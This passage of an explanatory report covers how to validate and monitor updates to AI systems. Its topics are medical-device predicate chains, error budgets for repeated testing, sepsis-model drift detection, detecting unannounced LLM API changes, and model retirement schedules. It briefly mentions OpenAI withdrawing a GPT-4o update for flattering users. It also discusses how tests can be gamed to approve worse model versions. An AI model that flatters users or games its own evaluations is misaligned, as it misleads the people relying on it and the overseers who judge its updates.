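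Medical devices provide a closer parallel. Most devices that need FDA clearance get it through the 510(k) process, by comparison with a device already sold, called the predicate. A device cleared this year can be the predicate for another next year, so small differences can add up along the chain. DePuy's ASR XL hip implant reached the market this way, through a chain of dozens of earlier devices and without a clinical trial of its own. The company recalled it in 2010 because too many of the implants were failing early.

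Afdideh and colleagues liken their fixed reference to the 510(k) process, but their reference is useful because it stays the same, whereas the predicate can change from one 510(k) clearance to the next. American law does limit this problem for devices with change control plans, since an update that the FDA hasn't reviewed can't serve as a predicate.

### Twenty chances to pass

Repeated testing can let useless or harmful updates through even if the baseline never moves. A test at the 5% level passes a useless update 5% of the time. If a developer tries 20 useless updates and tests each one on new data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a developer could choose from 100 slightly harmful updates, and at least one passed in 97.5% of the trials.

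Reusing one set of test cases adds another problem, because the developer learns from each result which changes score well on those cases. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who exploited this. The original model was the best possible one, so every change made it worse. The developer adjusted the weight of an irrelevant variable and, if the change passed, moved the weight further in the same direction.

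After a developer made 50 attempts on the same 100 test cases, ordinary testing had approved at least one inferior version 75% of the time. The tests indicated that the model's ranking score had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. The developer was trying to beat the test, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to the usual effect of reusing data.

### How to test many updates on limited data

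The simplest remedy is an error budget. The developer sets a limit, such as 5%, on the chance of approving any bad update in the whole series, then divides it among the tests. With 20 updates, each test gets 0.25%, and the chance that at least one useless update passes falls from 64% to 4.9%. The same method cut harmful releases from 97.5% to 3.0% in the simulation with 100 updates.

Equal division works if the developer chooses all the updates before seeing any results. If the results influence the next update, the budget also has to cover the updates the developer would have proposed after different results. There are two possible next updates after one pass-or-fail result, four after two results, and about 4.3 billion after 32.

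Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, divide the budget among all of them. Their system, ease.ml/ci, tests each new version automatically and tells the developer only whether it passed. Exact scores would create far more possible histories and give the developer more to fit to. For a test of whether accuracy is above a minimum, the number of test cases needed is:

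(H × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

H is the number of updates, δ is the error budget and ε is the allowed measurement error. With 32 updates, an error budget of 0.01% and an allowed measurement error of 5 percentage points, this gives (22.18 + 9.21) / 0.005, or about 6,280 cases. The number of cases stays manageable because it depends on the logarithm of the number of histories.

| How the developer tests 32 updates | Cases for a 5-point error | Cases for a 1-point error |
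| --- | --- | --- |
| One test set, results hidden from the developer | 2,536 | 63,381 |
| One test set, pass or fail revealed each time | 6,279 | 156,956 |
| A new test set for every update | About 81,000 | About 2 million |

Reusing data under these rules therefore takes far fewer test cases than replacing it every time. But the guarantee covers only the planned number of updates. The system counts them and raises an alarm when the test set is used up. The testers then supply fresh cases, and the developers may use the old ones for their own work. Testers can also replace the set as soon as an update passes. Until then every result has been a failure, so only one history of results is possible, and the test needs no more cases than if the results had been hidden from the developers.

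People also have to label the test cases, but they can skip those on which both versions agree. Renggli and colleagues calculate that if an update changes no more than 10% of the answers, about 2,200 new labels per update are enough to measure the change in accuracy to within 1 percentage point. Labeling them takes about three hours at five seconds each.

A developer can also recycle the error budget, so that when an update passes, its share goes to later tests. Feng and colleagues tried this on 15 updates, most of them good, with 800 test cases. On average, two updates passed when the budget was divided equally, and 4.5 passed when it was recycled. A more elaborate version raised the average to 5.5, but the developer had to specify in advance exactly how it expected to retrain the model. The closer the real updates stayed to that plan, the easier it was to approve good ones. A company with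 a predetermined change control plan has already written much of what this version requires.

### Learning, potential and retention

The measures applied to a surgical risk score in the first section can also reveal a slow decline in an adaptive model. Burgon and colleagues compare learning (the new version's gain on current data) with potential (the old version's loss from the change in data). If learning falls short of potential by 0.01 at every update, performance will be 0.10 lower after ten updates, even though no single result looked alarming.

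The third measure, retention, is the new version's average score on all the earlier test sets, with less weight on older ones. With three earlier sets, the weights from newest to oldest are 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. If the new version scores 0.84, 0.80 and 0.70 on them, in the same order, its retention is 0.80.

The weights make sense if the oldest patients no longer resemble anyone the hospital treats. If the hospital still treats similar patients, the average can hide a serious loss, because a drop of 0.10 on the oldest set lowers retention by only about 0.02. A maker should therefore check each old score as well as the average.

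The FDA researchers tested the measures on a model that classifies chest X-rays. They updated it four times as the source of the images changed, and repeated each experiment 25 times:

- With a gradual change and ordinary retraining, learning kept up with potential, and both the score and retention stayed fairly steady.
- With the same change but all except the last layer of the network frozen, the score fell gradually over the four updates. Learning never reached potential, but retention stayed fairly steady.
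- With a faster change across three groups of images, the score rose unevenly. It dipped when the third group arrived, even though retention improved.

The frozen network's maker could have repeated the old tests after every update, found nothing wrong, and missed a steady decline on current patients. The researchers don't propose pass marks for any of the measures, so a maker would still have to decide how large a shortfall to accept.

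### A limit for the whole life of a system

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) limits the chance that a developer ever releases a bad version, however many updates they propose. The analysts are AI agents that examine data and make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a drug product delivers the same dose to the body as the original. The aim is for them to say yes in at most 5% of the cases where the right answer is no.

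For each proposed update, the procedure has four steps:

1. The developer freezes the new version.
2. Software simulates new data for which the right answer is no, in many scenarios. One scenario might have 36 volunteers, of whom 10% drop out.
3. The new version and a standard statistical method analyze the same data.
4. Software calculates an upper confidence limit on the new version's rate of false yeses in each scenario, and approves the update only if every limit is 4.52% or less.

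The threshold is below 5% to leave room for a 0.5% chance that a bad version gets through at some point in the system's life (0.0452 + 0.9548 × 0.005 = 0.05). Most of that 0.5% is divided among the updates in shrinking shares. The second update gets a quarter of the first one's share, the third a ninth and the tenth a hundredth. Because these shares have a finite sum, the system can be updated any number of times without their total exceeding 0.5%.

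Later updates need more evidence, but the amount grows slowly. Suppose an update is tested in 20 scenarios and its true error rate is 1 percentage point below the threshold. By the researchers' formula, about 24,000 simulated data sets per scenario would give it at least a 95% chance of passing if it were the first update, and about 58,000 would be enough if it were the hundredth. The baseline can't creep because the threshold and the standard method stay the same, and the developer can't fit an update to the test data because they are generated only after the update is frozen.

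Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. When every update went straight into use, the rate of false yeses reached 9.8% in the drug example and 18.3% in a second example, about launching features in a shopping app. With the procedure, the rate never went above 4.5%. The final versions kept 82% and 96% of the power (the ability to detect real effects) that an ideal selector of valid updates would have had.

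The rule that approved any update that increased statistical power did worst. In the shopping example, it allowed a version that approved useless features 81.7% of the time. An analyst can detect every good feature by approving nearly everything, so a series of updates that each increase power can make it useless. Reusing one fixed set of simulated studies worked in the shopping example but allowed error rates above 5% in a fifth of the drug runs.

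The guarantee covers only the scenarios the software simulates. In the drug example, the approved versions exceeded 5% in up to 24 of 690 other scenarios, though never by more than 0.8 points. A bigger restriction is that the method needs a large supply of new cases with known answers. Statisticians can simulate those for a drug study, but the maker of an X-ray program would find that much harder.

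*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) also uses a fixed error budget, for agents that modify themselves. The main model stays frozen, and the agent may change only a small add-on to it and the software around it. This limits both what an update can break and how much it can improve.

### What strict rules cost

A fair way to judge a strict rule is to count the good updates it still approves. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared several rules on a program that classifies forest cover. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and every rule used the same 2,000 test cases throughout a run. Their own rule, REUSE, reveals only which change it approved, if any, and gives early rounds a larger share of the error budget.

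| Rule | Gain in accuracy (points) | Updates approved per run | Share that brought no real improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve the best score in each round | 7.04 | 13.0 | 19% |
| Divide the error budget equally | 2.35 | 1.3 | None |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | None |

Equal division gave up two-thirds of the possible gain, but with 10,000 test cases it gained 6.90 points, so most of the loss came from having too little data. The uncontrolled rule ended up doing as well as REUSE because its bad approvals did little lasting damage. That might be good enough for forest maps, but when a bad update to a medical device is approved, doctors use that version on patients until the next one replaces it.

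A strict rule can become impossible to satisfy when there is very little data. Zhang and colleagues updated small networks that read handwritten digits and required proof that no digit's accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. They had only about 36 test examples of each digit, which gave their method a margin of error of √(2 × ln 20 / 36), or 41 points, at the 5% level. To pass, an update would have had to raise accuracy on every digit by 38 points, but the networks were already about 95% accurate. The rule rejected every update, including some that had improved average accuracy.

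Sometimes the strict rule only delays patients' access to better versions of a model. In one of the bio-creep simulations, Feng and colleagues proposed a much better model in every round. All the rules that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 80%, according to the results table, although the text describes a gap of 4% between two of them. Averaged over the run, sensitivity was 75.3% under the strict rule and 79.0% when every update was approved.

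An old test set can also block updates that today's patients need. The five tumor models that AEGIS rejected did worse on the fixed scans, but the four with results on newly arriving scans scored between 0.900 and 0.931 on those. The version in use had scored 0.892 on an earlier batch. The newer scans may have been easier. Running the version in use on the same scans, as the learning measure requires, would have shown whether they were.

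Error budgets are least reliable when conditions keep changing. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, a 2020 follow-up to the bio-creep study, points out that the earlier protection holds only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. The original study had already found such a failure when the best model kept changing over a simulated seasonal cycle. The strict rule approved updates that looked better only for a while, and the final model had a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the original model. The original study suggested letting an automatic rule handle routine updates and having experts review the whole system every couple of years. Those experts could compare the current version with the original on today's patients, if the maker had kept the original in working order.

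## Does monitoring detect harmful drift soon enough?

If experts review a model only every couple of years, somebody has to monitor it between reviews to catch failures early. The proposal to accept less proof before release depends on how quickly they would notice a problem. A sudden change in a model's inputs or outputs can show up within a day. Confirming that the model has become less accurate usually takes weeks, and some harms never show up in the data.

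### Five things a hospital can watch

Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model scores 200 patients a day, of whom 10 (5%) have sepsis.

| What staff watch | Warning sign | When it appears | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Patients are suddenly five years older on average | The same day | Whether the model does worse on these patients |
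| Outputs | Twice as many patients set off an alert | The same day | Whether the model is wrong or more patients are ill |
| Outcomes | More septic patients had no alert | Once doctors have settled the diagnosis | What caused the misses |
| Complaints | Nurses report too many false alarms | When someone takes the trouble to report | Errors that nobody notices |
| Fixed probe questions | A stored case gets a different score | At the next test | Changes in patients or care |

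Staff can also look out for events that tend to cause drift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) offers hospitals a checklist of such events, including new scanners and blood tests, a switch to different diagnosis codes, a merger with rural clinics, and software updates that alter the definition of a variable the model uses. A hospital that hears about such a change beforehand can test the model straight away instead of waiting for an alarm.

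### How a control chart raises an alarm

A control chart tracks a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it crosses a preset limit. One kind, the CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), is good at picking up small failures that accumulate. Suppose the sepsis model normally catches 80% of septic patients, and the hospital wants to know if that falls to 70%. Staff keep a running total, which they update whenever doctors confirm a case:

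1. The total starts at 0.
2. If the model missed the patient, staff add 3.
3. If the model caught the patient, they subtract 1, but the total never goes below 0.
4. If the total reaches 30, they investigate.

The weights reflect how strongly each result counts as evidence for or against a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. A miss is 1.5 times as likely at 70% sensitivity as at 80% (0.3 / 0.2), and a catch is 1.14 times as likely at 80% as at 70% (0.8 / 0.7). The logarithms of those ratios are 0.405 and 0.134, which gives a weighting of about 3 to 1.

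While the model catches 80% of cases, the total tends to fall by 0.2 per septic patient (0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1), so it keeps returning to 0. If the catch rate drops to 70%, the total tends to rise by 0.2 per patient (0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1). Starting from 0, it then takes an average of about 118 septic patients to reach the alarm level of 30, compared with about 2,650 if the rate stays at 80%. With 10 septic patients a day, the alarm would detect the drop after about 12 days on average, and false alarms would occur about every nine months.

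The hospital could lower the limit to 20. The chart would then detect the fall after only about 70 patients, but it would raise a false alarm about every eight weeks. Staff who investigate that many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

### Why the answer takes six weeks

A single statistical test needs a similar amount of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital needs this many septic patients:

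(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3))² / 0.1² ≈ 109

The hospital sees that many patients in 11 days. But if it learns each patient's outcome only after 30 days, it can't finish the test until about 41 days after the fall. By then the model will have missed about 41 patients it would once have caught, about one a day.

Most of the delay in detecting harmful drift comes from waiting for outcomes, so getting outcomes sooner shortens it more than better statistics would. If doctors reviewed each patient's records within two days, the hospital would know in about 13 days whether harmful drift had occurred.

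Detection takes longer when the fall is smaller or the hospital has fewer septic patients. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% at the large hospital would take about 418 septic patients, or ten weeks including the wait. A hospital with one septic patient a day would need about four and a half months to detect the original 10-point fall. The large hospital would need just as long if the fall affected only a group that made up a tenth of its septic patients.

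### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, the electronic records company, released its first sepsis model in 2018. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), hundreds of American hospitals were using it before anyone had evaluated it independently.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations. About 88% of its alerts were false. Its ranking score was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), which combined three independent studies and got 0.65.

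The model seems to have been poor from the start, so this wasn't drift. If a hospital had measured changes against the model's first few months, it would have had no alarm. Doctors and nurses weren't well placed to notice either. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that they see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge a model's accuracy across a whole population. A hospital therefore needs to hold the model to a minimum standard as well as track whether it is getting worse.

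Drift may have come with the pandemic. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses had reported that there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The share of patients with an alert had been steady at 9% or 10% for two months. It rose to 11% in the week after the week of the first COVID-19 case, then to 15% and 21%.

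Charting the daily share of patients with alerts would probably have revealed the problem a week or more before Michigan paused the alerts. In a hospital with 200 patients, 9% is 18 alerts a day, and ordinary variation would rarely take the number above 30. At 21% there would be 42 alerts, so a single day's count would be enough to detect the increase. Confirming a fall in sensitivity would have taken the same hospital six weeks.

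We can't tell from the number of alerts whether the model had become less accurate. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee that switched the model off, call the alerts spurious because COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. But Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and they note that hospitals had canceled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and some of the extra alerts may have been right. Pausing the model was still reasonable, because the number of alerts had risen by 43% across the 24 hospitals while the number of patients had fallen by 35%, and nurses had less time to answer alerts.

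Slow drift is harder to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) took a model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 admissions, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed about one more case than before and raised seven more false alarms. Spread over eight or nine years, the extra missed cases amount to a loss of about one percentage point of sensitivity a year. Staff who compared each month with the previous one would not have noticed the decline, but they might have if they had compared each month with the original figures.

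Detection also depends on which measure staff chart. In a toy simulation in *Beyond P-Values*, Chakraborty (2026) showed a model whose ranking score stayed at about 0.83 all year while the average error in its predicted risks rose from 0.02 to 0.12. A hospital that charted only the ranking score would have missed the problem. The same pattern occurred with EuroSCORE, the heart surgery risk formula, over a decade of real operations.

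A model can also stay in use long after its faults are found. Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions at four health systems. The new one did better at all four, with ranking scores from 0.82 to 0.92. Yet in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version.

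The new version also needs monitoring. To catch 60% of septic patients, one of the four health systems had to set its alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, on a scale of 0 to 100. At that detection rate, only 13% to 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model locally.

### Few faults become official reports

At Michigan, nurses complained to a committee that could switch the model off. Reports to the regulator are a much weaker signal. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 adverse-event reports linked to 823 AI devices in the FDA's database between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, leaving about 20 for all the others. Every report lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked the date.

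The reporting system is designed for deaths, injuries and malfunctions that affect one patient at a time, and drift rarely appears as a single event of this kind. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom turn out to have it. The device is badly wrong, but no single case can show this, because any one healthy patient could be among the 20% expected not to have the disease. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it rather than report it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) mentions a health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of sepsis alerts in 2023.

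Recalls often come without such a warning. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. For 22 of the 43, they found no adverse-event report in the FDA's database and no safety notice from any of 18 European countries. Half of the recalls came more than 458 days after authorization.

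The FDA's 2025 draft guidance recommends that makers look for problems themselves, under "a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, 2025). Babic and colleagues would go further and have makers report every three months on known changes in their training data or in how hospitals use the device.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Monitoring a language model through an API is easier in one way, because anyone can send it the same questions again, but the results are still easy to misread. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the first draft of their paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. But every number in that test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score 0%. When they added numbers that weren't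 prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

Critics replied that the model's behavior had changed rather than its ability, and the figures partly support them. If half the numbers in the mixed test were prime, a model that nearly always answered "not prime" would score about 51%, so the June version had probably switched its usual answer. It had also become less likely to reason step by step when asked to, which explains part of the fall. But if the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have recognized about 70% of the non-primes to score 84%. Users who relied on the old prompts lost some accuracy, even if different prompts might have recovered it.

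OpenAI had labeled these as two different versions, so customers could tell without a test that the model had changed. They need a test when a provider changes a model without renaming it.

### Detecting an unannounced change

Repeating a full set of test questions is expensive. One project that tested five language models four times a day cost $5 a day, and its developer gave up after 40 days. Newer methods use very short requests to look for any change.

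In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detect changes to a model by sending its API the single letter "x" and asking for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers compare averages. In tests on altered copies of five open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

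Most APIs don't reveal the probabilities of a model's possible next words. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes without them, using prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first words. With randomness turned down as far as possible, most prompts always get the same first word, but these "border inputs" sometimes get one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can make it produce only one of the two.

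Suppose a model answers a border input with each of two words half the time. If a customer sends that input three times, all three answers will match a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed. The researchers therefore use five border inputs, which would all give matching answers by chance only about once in 1,000 checks (0.25⁵).

A third method is for customers who buy access through a reseller, which might secretly substitute a cheaper model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask for simple choices, such as a random number from a list. Models differ in how often they give each answer, so the researchers can compare the reseller's pattern of answers with that of a trusted source.

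| Method | Requests | Cost | Accuracy | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | One short prompt, every hour | $0.14 a year | 0.92 | Only 23% of the APIs checked return probabilities |
| Border inputs | Five short prompts, three times each, every hour | $2.20 a year | 0.90 | Researchers found none for about a fifth of APIs |
| Simple choices | 250 per audit | 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit | About 5% false alarms by design | Needs a trusted copy for comparison |

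The accuracy figures in the first two rows are the chance that a changed model gets a higher reading than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two rows use slightly different sets of models. The yearly costs assume OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

A 5% false alarm rate is fine for an occasional audit, but a customer who ran one every day would get about 18 false alarms a year. The other two teams avoided this in the field by setting a stricter standard. The researchers who used token probabilities checked 189 API services hourly for more than four months. They compared each day's answers with the previous day's and flagged a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they could have missed gradual changes. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models.

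The researchers used border inputs to check 53 services daily for 23 days, counting a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found eight changes. One matched a public notice from the supplier Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. Most of the other changes remain unconfirmed. The probability method's developers asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't answer and two declined to give details.

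These methods can detect that a model's output has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. A new graphics chip can shift the probabilities without making any answer worse, and Miao and colleagues found that altered settings could raise an alarm when the model was the same. The methods are useful mainly because they are cheap enough to run all the time. When one raises an alarm, the customer can run its full regression suite. A dishonest reseller could still defeat them by recognizing the test questions and sending only those to the real model.

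### Claude's faults in 2025

Even a developer with full access to its systems can be slow to notice a fault. The infrastructure errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 went undetected for weeks, according to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), refers to "reported quality issues", so complaints apparently helped Anthropic find the errors. Anthropic had identified the causes by September 12 and closed the incident on September 17.

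A fault that affects only some requests is hard to detect because the unaffected requests keep average accuracy high. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of test questions right, but only 60% of those sent to a faulty server. If 16% of requests go to that server, overall accuracy falls to 85.2%, and a developer needs about 270 questions to detect the fall with the same error rates as in the hospital example. If only 1% go there, accuracy falls to 89.7%, and the developer needs about 62,000 questions. A fault that affects few requests at first can therefore go unnoticed until it affects more.

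The cheap methods for outsiders would also have had trouble detecting the fault. The border-input method sends 15 requests a day, and only two or three of them would have encountered a fault that affected 16% of traffic. That method and token probabilities both cover only the start of an answer, so they would miss a fault that corrupted only later text.

Developers could reduce the problem by testing each group of servers separately. Sending the same 270 questions to only the faulty servers would clearly reveal a 30-point fall.

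### Harms that monitoring misses

Monitoring works best on faults that are common, sudden and easy to recognize. OpenAI needed only a few days to decide to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update, because millions of people were using it and the flattery was obvious.

Rare errors are almost as hard to count after release as in tests before it. If an update doubled an error that affected one patient in 10,000, the hospital with 200 patients a day would need well over a year to be reasonably sure that the rate had risen, even if staff recognized every error. A company that combined reports from 100 hospitals could tell within days, but only if they all recorded errors the same way.

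Some errors leave no record for years, such as when a model wrongly clears a cancerous mole. Doctors seldom biopsy a mole that the model has cleared, so almost every skin cancer the hospital knows about is one the model flagged. Until the missed cancers are found, the model's sensitivity will look excellent. The hospital can correct for this by having specialists examine a random sample of the patients the model cleared. If 1% of those patients have cancer, the specialists would have to examine about 100 people to find each one, so few hospitals would do it unless required to.

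Staff can also overestimate a model's performance by counting warnings that came too late to help. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that Epic's sepsis model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 53% when researchers used data from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. By the time doctors order that test, they already suspect an infection. A monitoring plan should count only alerts that arrive early enough to change a patient's treatment.

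### A trial of monitoring against fuller review

Nobody has yet shown whether patients do better when regulators demand more proof before release or when they rely on monitoring afterward. Ren and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. In their study, makers or regulators recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But the devices also differed in other ways, and a recall depends on somebody noticing the fault. For a typical device with no reported problems, the modelled risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily.

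A trial could answer the question more directly. Researchers would recruit makers of similar medical models and randomly assign each planned update to one of two routes. On the first route, the maker would complete a full clinical study before release and then monitor the model as usual. On the second, the maker would run a shorter set of tests, release the update in stages, and follow a strict monitoring plan that required a return to the old version if set limits were crossed.

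Trials would have to randomize updates as well as hospitals. If 60 hospitals installed the same bad update, a trial would include many patients but provide evidence about only one update.

A comparison of fuller review and monitoring should count harm from the day an update is ready to enter either route. Harm to patients kept on a worse model while a study runs would then count against fuller review, and harm that occurs before an alarm would count against monitoring. Independent doctors should review the same number of randomly chosen records from each route, without knowing which route the update took. Otherwise, monitored updates might look worse only because more people were checking them.

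The trial would need to be large. If 5% of updates were harmful and fuller review halved that, researchers would need about 900 updates on each route to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The FDA had authorized only 950 AI devices in total by August 2024, according to Babic and colleagues. Measuring average harm per patient would take fewer updates, but the trial would still provide little evidence about rare disasters.

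Researchers could start more cheaply by replaying old updates on stored hospital records, much as Williams and colleagues did with the forecasts in Perth. For each update, they could work out whether a fuller study would have stopped it, when a control chart would have raised an alarm, and how many patients the model would have missed by then. Researchers would still need the trial to measure how quickly staff would act on the alarm.

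## Who must re-validate when a supplier changes the model underneath?

A customer can detect a change in a supplier's model with little effort, but that doesn't show whether the customer's own product still works. Somebody has to test the product, and neither company can easily do it alone. The supplier knows what it changed but not how thousands of customers use the model, while the customer, who knows what the product is for, may not know that anything has changed.

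### Four systems in one hospital

The recalibrated surgical risk score and the ward alarm mentioned in the first section come from a longer example by CERRE, in which a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. An anesthesia adviser suggests more cautious doses for patients with high risk scores. The ward alarm has tight limits for high-risk patients and looser ones for everyone else, so that nurses get fewer needless alerts. A bed planner uses the alarm's estimates to help decide who needs intensive care and who can go home.

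The score's vendor planned the recalibration, so it probably isn't a substantial modification under EU law. But the anesthesia adviser and the alarm, which nobody has modified, may now receive scores that differ from those their vendors used in testing.

Suppose the hospital operates on 10,000 patients a year. The old score overestimated the risk for many elderly patients, so the recalibration moves 600 of them out of the high-risk class, and the alarm now uses its looser limits for them. If 60 of the 600 deteriorate, and the alarm catches 90% of such patients with tight limits but 75% with loose ones, it will miss 15 of them instead of 6.

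The alarm's vendor chose the alarm's limits for the groups that the old score produced, so it has to check those limits on the new groups. This applies even if these patients are less likely to die, as the new score predicts.

An aircraft engineer would classify the other systems as affected and re-test them. In the hospital, it may be that nobody is responsible for doing this. The score's vendor may not know which products use its output, and the other vendors may not hear about the update. The hospital knows how the systems connect but may lack the data to test them. The score's vendor could supply the old and new scores side by side for a few months, so that the other systems could keep using the old score until their vendors had tested the new one.

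### Leave the duty with the product's maker

The simplest rule is that a product's maker is responsible for it, no matter who changed the model. Customers then know whom to hold responsible, and the maker is best able to test the product for its actual use. The maker would pin the model's version, re-run its regression suite before switching versions, and monitor for changes the supplier didn't announce.

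In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to detect when a cloud supplier changes a model without notice. A product could still run on a changed model for most of a day before the next test, and a test with few cases would detect only large changes.

American quality rules fit this situation poorly. Lenz points out that they require a maker to re-verify a released device when its design changes, but a generative device may change without a distinct modification. If the supplier updates the model without telling the maker, the maker may never realize that it has a design change to verify.

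Pinning would solve much of this if pinned versions lasted. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialized variants, such as its coding models. Preview models may get only two weeks. OpenAI may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice and lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model, generally a year after release. The autumn 2024 version was more generous, promising at least six months' notice for most models and guaranteeing that new ones would be available for at least a year.

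The table measures each version's life from the date in its name to its shutdown.

| Pinned version | Shutdown | Life in months | Notice in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | January 2027 | 29 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | January 2027 | 21 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | December 2026 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | April 2027 | 12 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 3 | January 2026 | 22 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2026 | 14 | 2 |
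| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2026 | 12 | 2 |

For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, OpenAI gave half the notice that its policy sets for generally available models. A customer complained on its developer forum of a shutdown "without required notice".

### When the pinned version retires

Pinning a version postpones a change of model, but the supplier decides when to retire that version. Suppose a version lasts 12 months and takes the maker five months to validate. The maker can then use it for only seven months. To have each successor ready in time, the maker has to start validating a new version every seven months, so it is validating for five of every seven months. If versions lasted 24 months, it would be validating for five of every 19.

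A maker that waited for Anthropic's formal notice would have about two months for that five-month job. It can plan around the earliest retirement date instead, but it may not know which replacement to test. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Clarification needed*, quotes a retirement list that recommended GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol. A maker that had started testing GPT-5.5 could carry on, but GPT-5.5 will probably retire sooner than GPT-6.1 Sol.

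When OpenAI retires a model, it also shuts down the versions customers have fine-tuned from it. A company that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for its product will therefore lose that version when OpenAI retires GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. OpenAI will stop accepting new self-service fine-tuning jobs on January 6, so after that date the company won't be able to train a replacement that way.

Pinning also keeps only the model constant, not the service around it. In 2025, faults in the service running Claude corrupted some output, although the model version had not changed. Anthropic also removed the settings that control randomness from an October 2026 version of its API, so a maker that had turned randomness down to make its tests more repeatable can no longer do so in that version.

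What happens to a product that still calls a retired model depends on the supplier. Anthropic's API returns an error, so the product stops working. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reports that on December 1, 2026, Google announced automatic routing for some models due for retirement, and that existing products may continue to work. This apparently means another model will answer their requests. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes model names that always point to the latest stable Gemini model, so a maker that uses one can get a new model without choosing it.

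An error is safer for validation because the maker can't miss it. But a sudden failure could harm patients if the product helps to run a hospital ward. A supplier could avoid both problems by switching customers to a new model only with their consent, and keeping the old one available for a fee while customers finish testing. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for this. A maker could also run a downloadable model on its own computers, where no supplier could retire it, but would then have to maintain and secure the model itself.

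### Put duties on the supplier

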